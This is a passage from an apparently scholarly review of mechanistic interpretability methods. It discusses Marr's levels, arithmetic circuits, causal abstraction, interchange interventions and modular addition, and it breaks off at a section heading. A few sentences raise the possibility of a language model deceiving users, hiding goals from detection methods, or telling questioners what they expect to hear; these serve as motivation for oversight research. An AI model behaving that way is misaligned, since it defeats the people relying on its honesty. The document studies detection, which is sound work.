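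Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, work through an example in more detail. The task is factual recall, such as continuing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". At the computational level, the model has to complete the triple (France, capital, ?). Their candidate algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France, with capitals, and with the two together, then combines the scores and outputs the highest-scoring answer. Paris scores highest because it gains from both "France" and "capital", while Lyon gains only from "France" and Rome only from "capital".

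They add a level for primitives between the algorithm and its implementation, much like the level for mechanisms that Marr and Poggio included in 1976. Their candidate primitive is a key-value memory, a pair of vectors in which the key detects a pattern in the input and the value adds information associated with that pattern. MLP blocks and attention heads can both implement such a memory.

Each level limits what researchers can propose at the others. Researchers can use the algorithm to decide what to look for among the parts, such as something that promotes French cities when the model reads "France". Conversely, theorists can sometimes prove that a transformer cannot compute a certain function, which rules out any description in which a transformer computes it.

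Vilas and colleagues think research on factual recall suffered from the lack of such constraints. Researchers had located facts in the middle MLP blocks of a GPT model, but a later study found that those blocks were not necessarily the right place to edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that with a full account of the steps in recall, researchers might have described the blocks' role more accurately and predicted this result.

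Ku and colleagues make a more successful inference from behaviour. Models that handle both images and text can easily find an item with a distinctive feature, but they get worse at finding one defined by a combination of features as the number of other items grows. When describing several objects, they sometimes give one object's colour to another. People make similar mistakes when they have to take in many objects at once. Ku and colleagues conclude that the models process the objects in parallel and reuse the same features for different objects. This conclusion about the algorithm gives circuit researchers the specific question of how the network keeps track of which colour belongs to which shape.

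### The algorithmic level as a bridge

Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued about how to combine the levels for longer than interpretability researchers have, and some give the algorithmic level a special role. In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, Love (2015) imagines a scanner that records the state of every neuron at every moment. He argues that nobody could work out from its data alone how to teach children or treat depression. Interpretability researchers can already do the equivalent by recording every activation in a network exactly, and they still disagree about what the network is doing.

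Starting from the computational level has a different weakness, which is that a theory of what people compute is hard to refute from behaviour. Its defenders can blame any wrong prediction on people's limitations. *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) describes an experiment in which people learned to diagnose virtual patients by asking about their symptoms. Cooper and two colleagues had compared people's choices with three kinds of model: one based on the rules of probability, one that learned associations, and one that tested hypotheses. Each model reproduced the main results once the researchers added suitable assumptions about starting beliefs, memory or noise.

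Love recommends starting with models of the algorithm, which make predictions about both behaviour and internal activity. Psychologists had argued for decades about whether people classify a new item by comparing it with remembered examples or with an abstract prototype of each category. Models of both kinds fitted people's choices very well. Love and two colleagues then compared the models' internal states with brain scans from the same task, and the scans matched the example-based model better.

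In another study, people learned a rule that had exceptions. When the researchers directly compared brain activity on exceptions and on ordinary items, they found no significant difference. They then used a model of learning to estimate how strongly a person would recognise the item on each trial and how much they would correct themselves after feedback. These estimates tracked activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, so a hypothesis about the algorithm had helped the researchers find a pattern that they missed with the simpler comparison.

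This is encouraging for Eberle and colleagues, who also want to test candidate algorithms against internal activity. But Love's method depends on a good theory of how a model's steps correspond to parts of the brain, and the main weakness of Eberle and colleagues' route-finding study was that it lacked such a theory. The method also ranks only the candidates that someone has proposed, so the top-ranked one might still be wrong.

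### Cognitive architectures

Cooper and Peebles think that algorithmic models need a further constraint, because researchers who build a new model for every task can give each one whatever memory and attention it needs. Cooper and Peebles want researchers to choose one cognitive architecture, a theory of the mind's main subsystems and how they interact, and use it in their models of all tasks. Ku and colleagues note that Newell (1982) and Anderson (1990) had both suggested dividing Marr's algorithmic level into the algorithms and the architecture that runs them.

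Anderson's own architecture, ACT-R, shows how evidence about the brain can change a theory at this level. ACT-R originally had a single store for a person's current goal and the state of the problem they were working on. Brain scans suggested that changes in the goal and changes in the problem state were associated with activity in different regions, so Anderson split the store in two.

With language models, "architecture" usually means the arrangement of attention heads and MLP blocks that engineers choose before training. Vilas and colleagues warn against confusing these parts with the primitives that emerge during training. A cognitive architecture in Newell's and Anderson's sense would instead be a division of labour that the network had learned and used for many tasks. Induction heads and the heads behind function vectors might belong to one, since both contribute to many tasks. To establish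 that a network has such an architecture, researchers would need to identify the recurring parts and show how they pass information to one another and how this limits the algorithms the network can run.

### Objections to Marr's scheme

The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow once admired Marr's levels but now thinks his field relies on them too much. His first objection, in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024), is that the scheme favours the computational level. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, and wanted researchers to begin with the problem the system solves. Pillow accepts that this worked for locating sounds. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm that compares a sound's arrival times at the two ears, long before anyone had evidence of a suitable circuit in the brain. But the approach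 failed for recognising objects. Marr's algorithms proved fruitless, and systems that learned from large sets of images overtook them. Researchers recording from neurons also made important discoveries that no computational theory had anticipated, such as grid cells, which help an animal keep track of where it is.

Pillow also objects that the levels do not separate cleanly in brains and that the scheme is a poor way to classify research. His example is recurrent neural network models of the brain, which one could place at any of the three levels. The disagreement over which level circuits belong to is similar. Other authors have proposed two, four or seven levels, and Pillow sees no good reason to prefer three.

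These objections are stronger against Marr's recommended order of work than against using several levels. Vilas and colleagues also reject a purely top-down approach. Love says one could conclude that Marr's levels have outlived their usefulness, but he thinks they still help researchers say what they are contributing.

### When resources allow only one level

Few research groups can study every level at once. He et al. concede that this may not be feasible in a single study, and ask researchers to say which level their main claim is about. Vilas et al. add that an explanation with gaps is still worth testing, as long as researchers keep the gaps in mind. This is good advice for reporting results, but it doesn't help researchers choose a level.

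Supporters of several levels disagree about where to start. He and colleagues call the computational level "perhaps primary", while Love would start with the algorithm, as would Cooper and Peebles. The idea of mutual constraint suggests a better rule, which is to work at whichever level would eliminate the most hypotheses for the effort. For a network that adds, this might mean starting with behaviour. A few ten-digit sums could rule out a memorised table in minutes, whereas tracing a circuit might take months. Once the network has passed such tests, more sums would rule out little else, so it would make sense to look inside. Vilas and colleagues propose a check that applies at any level: if the hypothesised mechanism were absent, how likely would the method be to reveal this?

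### Whether trained networks have short descriptions

All of this assumes that there is an algorithm to find. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that there is one in networks that do complicated things. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and its programmers understand that code. But after training, the network's knowledge lies in millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think understanding requires a compact description, which many trained networks may not have.

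Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that strong play depends on a very large number of rules, and that a player who knew only a short list of them would still improve considerably by learning the rest. If so, a short summary of a strong Go network would describe a much weaker player. They also report that researchers had not readily compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions.

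Lillicrap and Kording argue that the world is too complex for a trained network to reduce to a simple algorithm. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and these facts don't follow from any general principle. They therefore recommend describing a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule, which fit in a few pages. This description also helps engineers build new networks, whereas trained weights are of little use beyond the task they already perform.

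However, such a description cannot distinguish between networks that share it. Morrison's hundred small networks all fitted the same description, yet they differed in which new tasks they learned faster. Someone who wants to know whether a particular language model is deceiving its users needs to know more than what it shares with the many others its developers may have trained in nearly the same way.

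The balloon example also conflates the information a network stores with the procedure for using it. The procedure for looking up a word is short even when the dictionary is long. Likewise, the algorithm that Vilas and colleagues propose for factual recall takes only a few lines, however many facts the model has stored. Go is a harder case, because the evaluation of positions itself seems hard to compress.

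Lillicrap and Kording say they would change their minds if an intermediate description of a network let people write the network directly instead of training it. Olah and colleagues did this on a small scale when they set the weights of curve detectors by hand, but nobody has come close to doing it for a whole network that recognises objects. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that compact models are possible where the world is simple, and give the example of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves.

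Training can also make a network simpler. In grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that measures of the network's complexity usually fall during this change, as if the network had replaced the memorised examples with something more compact. This is evidence that training can find a short rule when one exists, but it doesn't show that there is a short rule for recognising cats.

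### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Arithmetic is an important test because people know short algorithms for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how the language models Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J answer prompts such as "226 – 68 =". For each of the four basic operations, the researchers used 100 prompts to find a circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. They included only prompts that the model answered correctly and in which each number was a single token. For Llama 3 8B, this meant numbers up to 1,000.

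Activation patching in that model showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. The circuit had a faithfulness of 96 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues then found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Over 16 layers, this came to 3,200 neurons for each operation.

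Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One activates on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even or lies in a certain range. An automated procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such pattern, or heuristic. It counted a match if the prompts that most activated the neuron overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those that fit the pattern.

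No single heuristic can subtract, but several together can pick out one number. Suppose one neuron promotes answers between 150 and 180, another promotes answers below 165, and a third promotes answers ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order.

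They tested this by ablating all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. They also used the numbers in each prompt to predict which neurons the model would need. Ablating those neurons lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics.

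The account was less successful at explaining the model's mistakes. Prompts the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, contrary to the possibility Nikankin and colleagues had considered, that the model might fail when too few heuristics applied. Total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the failed prompts. They also used saved versions of Pythia to check whether heuristics replace an earlier method during training. Heuristics were already the main mechanism in the earliest version with good arithmetic, and they developed gradually from there, without the sudden change seen in grokking.

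Whether the title's phrase "without algorithms" is accurate depends on what "algorithm" means. Detecting patterns, adding up scores and choosing the highest is a procedure that operates on representations, so it counts as an algorithm in Marr's sense. But a full description would need thousands of rules, and there is no reason to expect them to work on much larger numbers. Column subtraction can be stated in a few lines and works on numbers of any size. Nikankin and colleagues point out that column methods need separate digits, which these models do not receive because "226" is one token. Models that read digits one at a time might use a different method.

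*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a more compact account of addition in three language models, including GPT-J. On this account, the models represent each number as a point on a helix, which records the number's size and its place in repeating cycles, such as the cycle of last digits. To add a and b, GPT-J combines their helices into a helix for a + b in the MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18, and later layers read the answer from it. This is known as the Clock algorithm because adding within a cycle is like turning the hand of a clock. At some layers, a helix for a + b with only nine parameters described the activity at the last token better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

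The two accounts could both be true of GPT-J. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 might work by reading one position in the cycle of last digits. The evidence for the Clock algorithm is also more about how the model represents the answer than how it computes it. The paper treats the helix for a + b as compelling evidence of the algorithm, but a large set of narrow rules might produce the same helix. To tell which produces it, researchers would have to show how the middle layers combine the two numbers. Until then, the arithmetic results show that a model may need a long description even for a task with a short algorithm, but they do not rule out a short description of the model.

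### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should expect such trouble in general. In their view, AI models are complex systems with huge numbers of parts and countless weak connections, and their overall behaviour is not apparent in any of the parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that interpretability should likewise begin with large-scale patterns.

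They also argue that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave something out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while people can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation at a time. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the dangers lie.

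Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. Months of work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, produced only a partial explanation of how it did one task. They favour representation engineering, which finds the pattern of activity across many neurons that represents a property such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses that pattern.

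The compression argument is a convincing reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain a whole model, but circuit researchers usually try to explain one behaviour at a time. Engineers can maintain programs too long for anyone to remember because they can look up the part they need. A model might similarly have many short explanations that nobody has to remember all at once. However, the arithmetic results suggest that the explanation of even one behaviour can be long.

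The point about unusual cases also counts against representation engineering. A single pattern for honesty is a much shorter summary than a circuit, so it should miss even more unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that engineers can measure whether changing the pattern makes a model more honest without understanding every case. That reply defends the technique well, but they would have to stop claiming that it explains the model.

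The sceptics disagree about the comparison with weather. Lillicrap and Kording mostly reject a similar comparison with gases. Gas atoms are interchangeable, so temperature and pressure can summarise billions of them, but each neuron may be unique and carry its own history. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough high-level model might be useful for some purposes, but they deny that a compact one could perform a complicated task. If they are right, moving to a higher level will not give Hendrycks and Hiscott a simple and complete account of a model either.

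Research on circuits and algorithms assumes that networks have explanations people can understand, at least for the behaviours that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this assumption explanatory optimism. Researchers can accept it for some behaviours and not others. The indirect object circuit supports it for one sentence pattern in a small model, although the backup heads show that the explanation was incomplete. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that theorists might look for a proof that some trained networks are impossible to understand. They also mention that future AI systems might understand networks that people cannot. Such systems would help with oversight only if people could check their conclusions.

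### Choosing a level by its usefulness

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took a more pragmatic view in 2025, arguing that researchers should choose whichever level helps with the problem they want to solve. They can do this without settling whether networks in general have compact algorithms. A simple classifier may be enough to detect harmful requests, for instance. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, did worse than a simple baseline at this task, and that Google DeepMind gave work on them a lower priority after disappointing results. Finding out why a model gets certain sums wrong would require a much more detailed description.

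Usefulness depends on the user's aims, however. Lillicrap and Kording also appeal to usefulness, but they recommend the training procedure because they have in mind people who want to build new networks. The pragmatic view also works best when success is easy to measure, as when engineers count how many harmful requests a classifier catches in a labelled set. Researchers can't count how many hidden goals a method has missed in ordinary models, because nobody knows which of those models have them. They can partly get around this by training models with goals they have chosen and checking whether the method finds them, but it might still miss goals that arise in other ways.

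## Whether the evidence can single out one algorithm

Anyone who thinks a trained network follows a short algorithm has to show which one. The network's outputs are rarely enough to show this, so researchers also test candidate algorithms by intervening inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory of such tests, intended to rule out "just-so" stories, which are algorithms that sound plausible but have nothing to do with what happens inside the network.

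### Swapping an intermediate value

The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables in which later values depend on earlier ones. The algorithm has a few variables with clear meanings, and the network has a great many activations. A researcher proposes which part of the network corresponds to each of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network:

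network after an intervention, translated = algorithm after the matching intervention.

The most common intervention is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. In a network, this is activation patching, except that researchers first use the algorithm to work out exactly what the output should be.

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. A researcher suspects that it first computes a + b and then adds c, and that a certain group of neurons holds a + b. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a second input, say 7, 9 and 6, and records the activity of those neurons. The researcher then runs the network on 2, 3 and 4, but overwrites the same neurons with the recorded activity. If the hypothesis is right, the network now has 7 + 9 = 16 in place of 2 + 3 = 5. It should add 4 and output 20, which is the correct sum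 for neither input. Other outputs would suggest other explanations:

| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 16 + 4 = 20 |
| b + c | 2 + 15 = 17 |
| b alone | 2 + 9 + 4 = 15 |
| The whole sum | 22 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

A swap of this kind can distinguish (a + b) + c from a + (b + c), because their intermediate values depend on different inputs. It could not do so for 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1), which both gave 22.

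A single swap might give the right output by luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The score is called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's ÷ all pairs tested.

Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and therefore 1,000,000 ordered pairs. If the outputs matched on 950,000 of them, the accuracy would be 95 per cent. For larger tasks, researchers test a random sample. A network with two possible outputs can score about 50 per cent by chance.

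### Counting the explanations of small networks

A perfect score identifies the algorithm only if no other algorithm also gets one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this holds, using networks small enough that they could try very large numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They ran one search for explanations starting from circuits and another starting from algorithms.

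In the search that started from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each of these circuits by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. An assignment was valid if each neuron's activity matched the output of its gate, given the gates that fed into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

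The search that started from algorithms tested two formulas for XOR, using interchange interventions to look for neurons that held their intermediate values. One formula was "at least one input is 1, but not both". The other was "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not". Both formulas achieved perfect accuracy, with a total of 159 different alignments between intermediate values and neurons.

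These totals overstate the disagreement. Circuits did not have to be minimal, so a working circuit with a harmless extra connection counted as a separate circuit. Some interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. The first two differ only in what the last neuron would do if both neurons feeding into it stood for 0, and none of the four possible inputs produces that state. A researcher could decide between them by forcing both neurons into it.

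The interchange test also ruled out most of the algorithms. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas, and only four had perfect alignments. Two of the four are the same "at least one, but not both" procedure with 0 and 1 reversed in the intermediate values. The other two add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. In the first network, however, the two formulas that passed are different algorithms, because only one of them distinguishes the input 0, 1 from the input 1, 0 in its intermediate steps.

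Perfect accuracy is also easier to reach on XOR than on most tasks, because two binary inputs allow only a few pairs and every output is a single bit. Méloux and colleagues therefore varied the setting to see whether the problem persisted.

| Change | Circuit interpretations | Alignments with algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
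| The network learns up to four gates at once | Fewer | Fewer |
| Training inputs contain noise | Mean rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Training continues until the error is very low | Little change | Slightly fewer algorithms pass |
| Some inputs are much more common in training | More | No significant change |

Network size made the largest difference. Of the networks of different sizes, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates, because in these experiments the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

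The drop in the number of explanations with more gates is encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks and may have less spare capacity for each, but the number did not fall significantly further beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects this should show why the problem would disappear. Whether repeated searches of one language model return the same circuit is a separate empirical question.

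### Alignments that use patterns across neurons

Méloux and colleagues looked for each variable in particular neurons, but in larger networks researchers usually look for variables in patterns of activity across a layer. They use a reversible map to convert the layer's activity into new coordinates, swap one or more of them, and convert the result back. In most studies, researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they assume that each property corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity.

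Even linear maps can give two rival algorithms a perfect score. Suppose a network has one layer of three neurons, which hold a, b and c, and an output that adds all three in one step. We can describe the first two neurons by their sum and difference, which are 5 and −1 for the input 2, 3 and 4. If we replace the sum with 16, from the input 7, 9 and 6, and leave the difference at −1, the two neurons become 7.5 and 8.5. The network then outputs 7.5 + 8.5 + 4 = 20, just as (a + b) + c predicts.

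The same procedure works for b and c. Their sum changes from 7 to 15 and their difference stays at −1, so the two neurons now hold 7 and 8. The network outputs 2 + 7 + 8 = 17, as a + (b + c) predicts. Both alignments succeed for every pair of inputs, although the network never adds two of the numbers before the third.

### When any map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result about maps that can take any reversible form. If a network meets five conditions, every algorithm for its task has a perfect alignment with it:

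- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some pattern of activity leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in a suitable order and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding in computer arithmetic. They also cite evidence that language models come close enough to meeting the third in practice.

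The network that adds a, b and c illustrates why the result holds. Every input produces different activity in each layer, so each layer contains all the information about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can encode all of that information in every coordinate, because one real number has enough digits to identify any item in a countable list. The coordinate that stands for a + b can therefore identify the whole input, such as 7, 9 and 6.

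Swapping this coordinate into a run on 2, 3 and 4 creates a mixture of coordinates that no ordinary input produces, so whoever designs the map can choose what activity the mixture converts back to. To support (a + b) + c, they choose activity that makes the rest of the network output 20. To support a + (b + c), they build a different map, where the mixture converts to activity that makes the network output 17. The third condition guarantees that suitable activity exists, and there is enough of it to give every mixture its own pattern, so the map remains reversible. The swaps then produce the algorithm's answers because the designer built those answers into the map.

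This proves only that such maps exist, and they might be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on the indirect object task, using Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named in the sentence. With a non-linear map, it reached 100 per cent accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

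The choice of map also changed conclusions about where a network performs a step. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to output true if two pairs of objects both matched or both differed, and false otherwise. With linear maps, the result of comparing the objects in each pair was much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two. With non-linear maps, it was easy to find in all three.

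Researchers thus face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, and if they allow every map, a perfect score means nothing. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the language models, but admit they cannot formally justify this. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

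### Judging a map by new cases

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem in philosophy, arguing that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. A common reply was that causes and effects in the system must match those in the computation. Sutter's maps satisfy that requirement, so in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) regard the new result as a stronger version of the old argument. They accept a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm that allows unrestricted maps, because an experimenter can use such a map to control the network. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense explains its behaviour well.

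One of their examples uses the task of comparing two pairs. The natural algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. A circuit could instead compare the first pair and separately work out the final answer from all four objects at once, without ever comparing the second pair as its own step. We can still reconstruct that comparison, because the second pair matches exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the natural algorithm. But to change the result of the first comparison while leaving the second alone, an experimenter would have to alter how the circuit calculates its final answer. Most people would say that the circuit does not really work by comparing each pair.

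Geiger and colleagues justify this reaction by noting that people usually want an explanation to predict new cases, not just cover a fixed list of behaviours. If a child solves the task for shapes and faces by judging whether each pair is the same, we can expect the child to solve it for arrows too. This prediction depends on the child representing arrows in the same way as shapes and faces. A map contrived to fit shapes and faces gives no reason to make the prediction, whereas a map that follows the system's own way of encoding things may well give one. Geiger and colleagues think this could partly justify linear maps, though they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

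Sutter and colleagues' experiments partly support this reply. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also describe the contrived maps as strikingly difficult to find. That was true for one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on a task of comparing pairs. This algorithm copied the first object and then computed the answer directly, and its score stayed near 50 per cent. But non-linear maps worked almost perfectly for the other two.

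A test of generalisation has to use cases that differ enough from the training set, and researchers have to decide how much is enough. The maps for untrained language models scored 100 per cent on sentences the maps had not been trained on, and the failure appeared only when the test used unfamiliar names. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network as a control, and give little weight to an alignment that does equally well there.

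Requiring maps to generalise can rule out contrived ones and still leave more than one algorithm. In the network whose three neurons hold a, b and c, both linear alignments work for every number, so testing new sums can't distinguish them. The sensible conclusion is that the network adds all three numbers at once, which also explains why both alignments work.

### Whether circuits and algorithms suffer equally

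Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer and no noise, and found an average of 107,000 circuit interpretations per network but only about ten alignments, spread over fewer than three algorithms. Much of this gap probably arises because circuit interpretations had to fit only the activity on ordinary inputs, while algorithms had to predict what happens after a swap. Researchers can also intervene on circuits, as Wang and colleagues did with attention heads, and doing so would eliminate many of the interpretations.

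Having several circuits is also less of a problem than it seems. Two different circuits can both be capable of computing XOR, much as GPT-2 small has both name movers and backups for them. The result refutes only the assumption that there must be a single circuit to find, which Méloux and colleagues see in earlier papers' use of phrases such as "the circuit". Ablations in the full network can show which of the possible circuits it normally relies on.

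The theorem about unrestricted maps is also less of a problem for a bare circuit of attention heads, because the architecture defines the heads and researchers don't have to fit a map to find them. The problem returns when researchers say what the heads' activity represents, or replace the heads with features learned from data.

There are fewer rival algorithms, but the differences between them are more serious, because when summing a, b and c, a network that adds a and b first works differently from one that adds b and c first. Researchers can therefore doubt both which steps an interpreted circuit performs and where it performs them.

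### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each lets people predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who only wants to change a network's output could use either of two working alignments.

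When explanations make different predictions, researchers can choose between them by testing those predictions. They might ablate a part that only one explanation treats as necessary, or see which other tasks the network learns fastest. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter versions of causal abstraction that would have to account for the parts an explanation leaves out. They further suggest using several criteria together, as Vilas and colleagues recommend.

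Some questions can be answered without identifying the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask only whether two networks share one. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as closely as it resembles the first. They measure resemblance by how well a linear map can convert one network's internal activity into the other's.

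Researchers tested a method for comparing algorithms on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. The method therefore detected broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches. But it assumes that researchers can tell which parts are irrelevant to the task, which is harder when many circuits could do the same job.

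How much it matters to single out one algorithm depends on which explanations still fit the evidence. Suppose a language model gives true answers in every test, and two explanations fit all the evidence. Either the model works out what is true and says it, or it works out what the questioner expects to hear, which in the tests was always the truth. Anyone deciding whether to trust the model needs to rule out the second explanation, but doesn't need to choose between versions of the first that differ only in the order of their steps.

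## At which level networks that solve the same task are alike

The work on GPT-2 small matters mainly if its results also hold for other language models, as they should under the universality hypothesis. But two networks can be alike at one level and different at another. If networks that solve the same task use different circuits to carry out the same algorithm, researchers should make general claims about algorithms.

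### What makes two circuits the same

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers need some other way to match up circuits in different networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits in two models could correspond:

- Function: the components do the same job, wherever they are.
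- Position: the components are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Development: the components appear at a similar point in training.
- Relation: the components interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head relies on a head that attends to the previous token.
- Configuration: the components occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights or activity.

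Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. A match in other respects gives more reason to think that a finding about one circuit will hold for the other. Across many models, induction heads match in function, in how they relate to other components and in when they develop, and they tend to be at similar relative depths.

Whether two circuits do the same job depends on how finely one describes the job. All networks that add correctly are alike in that they add, but only because researchers selected them for it. It is more informative to test whether they also share a description that could have been false of some of them. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for modular addition.

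### Adding by turning round a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and worked out how they solve it. The networks convert addition into rotation. On a circle with seven positions, 5 is five sevenths of a full turn and 4 is four sevenths. Together they make nine sevenths, which ends at the same place as two sevenths.

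*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. The network first represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b in the same way. For a modulus of 7, ω = 2πk/7, where the whole number k is a frequency: it gives the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 6 wrap round the circle. The network then combines the two inputs using standard identities such as

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb).

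Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)) and adds up the scores from several frequencies. The cosine of zero is 1, so the right answer gets the highest possible score at every frequency. These are the scores for 5 + 4:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
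| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

At each frequency, two wrong answers score 0.62, but they score poorly at the other frequencies, so the sum peaks at 2. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. With a modulus of 113 and only the frequency k = 1, a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998.

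Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and activations and by ablating particular frequencies. They found that the rotation algorithm develops gradually before the sudden improvement in grokking, and that the network removes its memorised answers only later. For part of its training, the network therefore contains two solutions to the same task.

### Averaging instead of rotating

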